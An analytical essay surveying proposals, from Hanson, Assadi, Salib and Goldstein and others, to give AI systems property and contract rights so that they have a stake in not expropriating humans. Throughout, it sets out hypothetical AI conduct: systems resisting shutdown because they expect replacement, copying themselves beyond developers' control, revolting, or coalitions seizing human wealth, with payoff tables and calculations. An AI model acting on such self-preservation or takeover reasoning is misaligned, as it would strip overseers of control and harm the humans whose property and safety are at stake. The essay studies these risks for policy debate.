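Hanson explained the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, why such a law might protect people who can't defend themselves. Everyone else could band together today and take everything the retired own. But organising this would take a lot of effort, so the victims would need to own enough to make it worthwhile. One robbery would also make the next easier to organise, and many of the robbers would have reason to fear becoming victims. Groups with many ties to the rest of society would hear of the plan early and could fight back or suggest another target. Hanson therefore wanted machine minds to live, work and trade among humans.

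Hanson noted in *Retiring Humans* that after he gave a talk to about 70 retired people, many still thought only empathy protected them. They have a point, since the way retirees are treated doesn't show whether empathy or self-interest protects them. Retirees also vote, and most workers expect to retire one day.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, proposes the better test of looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Others do take their property more often, but the post suggests, only as an impression, that these groups still keep much more than they would without law.

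### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes giving AI systems the right to earn wages and own things, so that they have something to lose if property becomes insecure. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly a trillion dollars, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their businesses invest less, so even the states that took the wealth would find less to buy with it.

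His main evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned the peasants' crops. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures don't show how much of the damage came from expropriation.

Assadi then imagines a future in which humans no longer work and there are three kinds of AI system, ranked from A, the least capable, to C, the most capable. If the AI systems take human property on the grounds that humans are useless, the A systems can expect to lose theirs once better models make them useless too. The A systems might stop working in protest. Even if the C systems were safe from robbery, they might then have to pay more for the other systems' labour.

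This argument doesn't require AI systems to like people. Assadi calls secure property a focal point, meaning an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect everyone else to. He also points out that hunter-gatherers force good hunters to share their kills, so respect for property isn't an inborn human trait that AI systems would have to inherit. AI systems would need lasting goals, though, and he didn't think Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when he wrote, was ready for property rights.

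### Trade instead of a single fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal but argue for it differently. They start from an AI system that can plan and act in the world and whose goals partly differ from those of the company that owns it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by, say, 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to replace it. The system can't reach its goals if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to switch it off.

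Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The numbers below are only illustrative, and each cell gives the humans' payoff first.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Humans attack | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 3 by attacking and 2 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

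Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. They say a simple right not to be shut down wouldn't help either, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AI became more powerful, and they would lose about as much as the AI gained. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would also fail, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

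Salib and Goldstein instead want AI systems to be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, people might trade computing power for a cancer cure. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it.

Suppose trade is worth 0.1 to each side in the first year of peace, and each later year counts 5% less than the one before. Its total value is then

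0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2

Peace is now worth 4 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent still brings 3 and ends the trade. If each side expects the other to stay peaceful, neither attacks. But if either expects an attack, attacking is still its better choice, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

If there is less to trade, and trade brings only 0.04 a year, peace is worth 2.8, which is again less than the gain from attacking. This is a problem for idle owners because their property, unlike a nurse's work, would still be there if someone killed them. An AI that rents a warehouse from an idle owner could save the rent by taking the warehouse.

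Salib and Goldstein reply that people may be able to sell their labour for longer than many expect. Even if AI were better at every task, its time could be so valuable that it would pay humans to do the less important tasks. This requires AI labour to stay scarce, which is doubtful if one more copy costs less than a person's lunch. It would also protect only people who work. Assadi's version is more relevant to idle owners because it doesn't assume that AI systems want human labour.

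In the first post of his series *Classical Liberal AGI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to outcompete people completely, so that their shares and state transfers will be worth something only if AI systems follow existing law. He argues that AI systems would have good reason to do so at first, because humans own the factories and power supplies those systems need. An AI firm could build its own economy in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing a car factory.

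Patel compares AI systems to American workers with six-figure salaries. He says about a fifth of these workers' income goes to old people, and that they pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, not because they care about a millionaire pensioner in Illinois. A tax rate of 99% might change their minds.

Old people, however, can vote for their pensions. A reader of Patel's post objects that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. Patel's comparison holds only as long as humans, or AI systems that answer to them, can collect the tax.

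### Why AI systems without rights might revolt

Giving AI systems wealth of their own could make them less likely to take ours, because an AI that owns nothing loses nothing directly when property becomes insecure. If such an AI also expects people to shut it down, it has a reason to revolt even if it feels no resentment.

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that agents with unwanted goals will seek autonomy for this reason. They might copy themselves to computers outside their developer's control, or ask people for the right to own property and make contracts.

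Assadi adds that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing. In the revolt led by Spartacus, slaves crucified captured Roman citizens, and in 1804 Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. The rebels in both cases had suffered terribly, so these cases are weak evidence about machines that may feel nothing. But they show how denying rights to one class can create two clear sides in a conflict.

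A company that uses AI systems without rights might also underestimate the danger of a revolt, because a revolt would hurt everyone and the company would suffer only part of the harm. Assadi compares such a company to slave owners in Virginia, where legislators debated abolition after Nat Turner's 1831 rebellion. He argues that if AI systems could keep their wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building systems that wanted to repay it, so it would have a direct financial reason to get their goals right.

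Filan objects that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could presumably train it to do anything else people want, including leaving their property alone. Assadi agrees that rights would add little if such training worked forever. He expects it to be easy with the first capable systems, but thinks the values of later generations could drift as people and machines keep copying and changing the systems.

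Another weakness is that AI systems may not be able to rely on human promises. A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an Effective Altruism Forum post in favour of AI rights, asks what would stop humans from passing a law to confiscate the AI systems' wealth. If AI systems expected such a law, owning property would give them little reason to respect human property. Another commenter replies that humans would eventually lose more from ending trade than they gained by confiscating the wealth.

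### Whether AI systems could rob only humans

Whether AI systems would fear being next if humans lost their property depends on whether they see humans as part of the same group as themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), predicts that they would exclude humans from the rule of law without worrying that they would do the same to one another. If you see a farmer take eggs from his hen, you don't conclude that he would rob his neighbours.

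The supplement also imagines a city where the law gives most of the property to mice, and the human inhabitants have to obey them. We can't say when or how this would end, but we can expect people to soon hold nearly all the real power.

In his interview with Filan, Assadi says that how people treat animals is a poor guide to how AI systems would treat humans, because humans can understand an offer and animals can't. Ants could do useful jobs such as cleaning pipes, but people can't explain a wage to them. A man who sells ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's software or corporate structure, but Amazon doesn't take his cart, and the two share a legal system that he understands well enough.

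Filan points out that humans kill pigs without fearing that a future AI will treat humans the same way. Assadi replies that pigs don't follow any rule against killing pigs, and that most people have never considered how AI might judge them, while every AI system would know that better ones were coming. The second reply is stronger, but it leaves open whether AI systems would see robbing humans as a precedent.

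AI systems would have good reason to worry about a rule that whoever is useless loses everything. But they could just as easily agree that humans lose everything and AI systems keep what they own, even when obsolete. That rule would be simple to state and easy to check, and it would protect every AI system that voted for it. Assadi's argument works only if AI systems doubt that such a rule would last.

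AI systems would doubt more strongly that robbery would stop with humans if the line between humans and AI were hard to draw. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* notes that a clear boundary can make robbing humans look like a special case, with no obvious next victim. So it recommends a wide variety of robots, mixtures of humans and machines, and the same law for all. Hanson likewise wanted as much integration as possible. State laws that deny legal personhood to every AI system draw the kind of clear line the post warns against.

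### What conquerors left to the conquered

Assadi supports his case with examples of strong societies that took over weak ones. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands, and the Nizam of Hyderabad kept his state until 1948, after the British had left. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. According to Assadi, the Mongols first planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

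The Mongols had a reason to spare the peasants because they could tax them, but that reason wouldn't apply to idle humans. The nobles are better examples, though in Assadi's account the Aztec royalty also served a function. The Spanish kept them on because people were used to obeying them, which made Mexico easier to govern.

The Cherokees in the American South are the hardest case for Assadi. He describes President Jefferson's policy as a partly forced bargain: the Cherokees would take up modern farming, which needed less land, and give up most of the rest of their land. Andrew Jackson's government later broke the treaties and removed them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the removal was irrational because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and fought harder.

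Even if the removal was costly, white Americans didn't stop trusting their own property rights. Georgia distributed Cherokee land by lottery to settlers, who went on buying and selling it. The people who feared being next were other Native Americans. This is good evidence that a society can rob outsiders on a large scale and still keep its members' property secure.

Assadi concedes that in Tasmania total expropriation may have been rational for the colonists. European settlers killed many of the island's Aboriginal people in the early nineteenth century and moved most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where many died of disease. He attributes the outcome to the huge technological gap and to the lack of a shared law or a government the settlers could negotiate with. AI systems that developed gradually within human society would start out under its law. Even so, his examples are better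 evidence that conquerors often spare people than that they let them keep their wealth. Jefferson's plan, which he calls economically rational, would have taken perhaps nine-tenths of the land.

### Whether AI systems would still need the rule

People need property law partly because they can't read each other's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement suggests that AI systems could inspect one another to check for honesty, or redesign themselves to make such inspection possible. Two systems might also build a third that both trusted to act for them. Humans couldn't safely join such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one.

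Assadi expects AI systems to coordinate better than people but not perfectly. In bargaining theory, even rational parties fail to agree if they hide their strength or can't commit to keeping a promise. Today's neural networks are too opaque for a quick inspection to solve these problems. If the parties built an enforcer together, one of them could add a back door.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes another obstacle, which is that a group planning to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without alerting anyone who would report the plan. Each new recruit increases the risk of exposure. This should hold for machines too if many independent ones share power, but conspirators that run on the same model have less reason to fear that one will report the others. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face show that large groups can already form quickly, at least when the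 members work on the same kind of task.

A single AI that overtook everyone else would have no need for property law, and Assadi admits that his proposal would fail against it. The chance of one AI overtaking everyone else depends partly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software could do so at an accelerating rate for a time.

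Assadi thinks it about as likely as not that r has been above 1 in recent years. But he gives such an explosion only a 5–10% chance, because the AI systems would have to work with the chips they already had and produce their own training data. He published these estimates by January 2026. METR has since estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is still far less dramatic than an AI overtaking everyone else in days.

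### Bees that go back to work

Fear of expropriation harms an economy mainly because frightened people work and invest less. The obedient machines Borretti describes in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* wouldn't react this way. He compares them to bees, which go back to work after someone takes their honey.

This is a strong objection to Hanson and Assadi if the machines own nothing and will work for whoever controls them, but a weaker one if they have savings and goals of their own. A machine that was saving for a data centre might stop if the government had just confiscated the one next door. So part of the case for giving AI systems property is that they would then be less likely to keep producing, as bees do, after their output is taken.

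In Borretti's story, though, the state takes the honey, and the bees decide nothing. AI systems with property could protect human owners from other AI systems, but a government with obedient machines could still take the owners' shares.

The victims could also cause destruction. Assadi points out that weak groups often do costly damage in wars they lose, and that computers are easier to break than land. Filan replies that AI systems would spend more on guarding computers as the computers became more valuable.

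### Small risks over many generations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains that think much faster than people. He called it a reasonable hope that ordinary humans would become the retirees of this world, because they would own everything at the start and ems would rely on the same legal and financial systems as humans.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that ems would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance over a human year would be around 40%. With a hundred generations, the calculation is

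1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

In an exchange that also appeared on Econlib, Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his book covers. Caplan answered that in Hanson's own scenario, humans would probably not last beyond the first year.

Caplan calculates his figure as if the risk in each generation were independent of earlier generations. Suppose instead that the em world is either stable, with no risk at all, or unstable, with a 1% risk per generation, and that both are equally likely. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the chance of expropriation is about 32% after a hundred generations and never exceeds 50%. With an independent 0.5% risk in each generation, it would pass 99% after a thousand. The long-run risk therefore depends mostly on whether each peaceful generation makes the next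 one more likely to stay peaceful.

Caplan didn't expect the disaster. He thought people would choose docile ems to copy, and Boudry and Friederich later made a similar argument using dog breeding. Filan raises a similar worry about AI systems, suggesting that one successful theft could give the others less reason to hold back, setting off a chain reaction.

In the interview, Assadi guesses that the risk of human extinction or slavery would be about 5–10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. He attributes much of the remaining risk to a single AI that suddenly overtakes everyone.

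### How large a share self-interest could protect

Hanson's remark that victims must own enough to be worth robbing suggests a simple calculation. Let humans hold a share s of all wealth and AI systems the rest, and suppose that taking the humans' share destroys a share d of the total. A united coalition of AI systems has 1 − s before the seizure and 1 − d afterwards. It gains if

1 − d > 1 − s, or d < s

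The table shows the results, with the last column assuming that the seizure destroys 5% of all wealth.

| Human share | Loss needed to make seizure unprofitable | Change in AI wealth if seizure destroys 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everything | From nothing to 95% of the old total |
| 60% | More than 60% | +138% |
| 20% | More than 20% | +19% |
| 5% | More than 5% | No change |
| 1% | More than 1% | −4% |

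Self-interest protects a small human share of wealth far better than a large one. A coalition of AI systems would hold back from seizing 1% of everything if it risked even a small disturbance to markets, but it would hold back from seizing 60% only if it risked a ruinous loss. Self-interest hardly restrains AI systems that own nothing.

Humans might still live comfortably on a small share. One percent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's would be ten times today's entire economy. The danger is greater while the human share is falling. If 1% of human-held capital passed to newcomers each round, as in the earlier example, that share would take about 298 rounds to fall to 5%.

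The coalition could also take only part of what humans own. If humans hold 5% of all wealth and seizing it all would destroy 6%, the coalition leaves them alone. But if it could take a tenth of their wealth, or 0.5% of the total, and destroy only 0.2%, it would gain. A special tax on human owners might frighten other owners much less than outright seizure, so the calculation gives humans little protection against gradual losses.

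This illustration leaves out several things that could change the result. Retaliation by humans, or by machines loyal to them, would add to the loss. Concern for humans would make seizure less attractive. If the coalition counted each euro humans lost as half a euro lost to itself, it would gain only if d were below half of s. If it instead resented humans just as strongly, and counted each euro they lost as half a euro gained, it would seize their wealth whenever d was below one and a half times s. For a human share of 1%, resentment would raise the limit only from 1% to 1.5%.

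The most important omission is that AI systems may not be united. Division makes a general seizure harder to organise, but it also gives each system less reason to fear damaging the economy. Suppose one AI system owns a ten-thousandth of all wealth and steals ten times that amount from humans, and the resulting panic destroys 1% of everything. The thief still ends up about eleven times as rich, because other owners bear nearly all the damage.

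Fear of being robbed next would not stop this AI system from stealing, so other AI systems would have to stop it. Assadi suggests that AI systems might police one another to protect the whole property system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.
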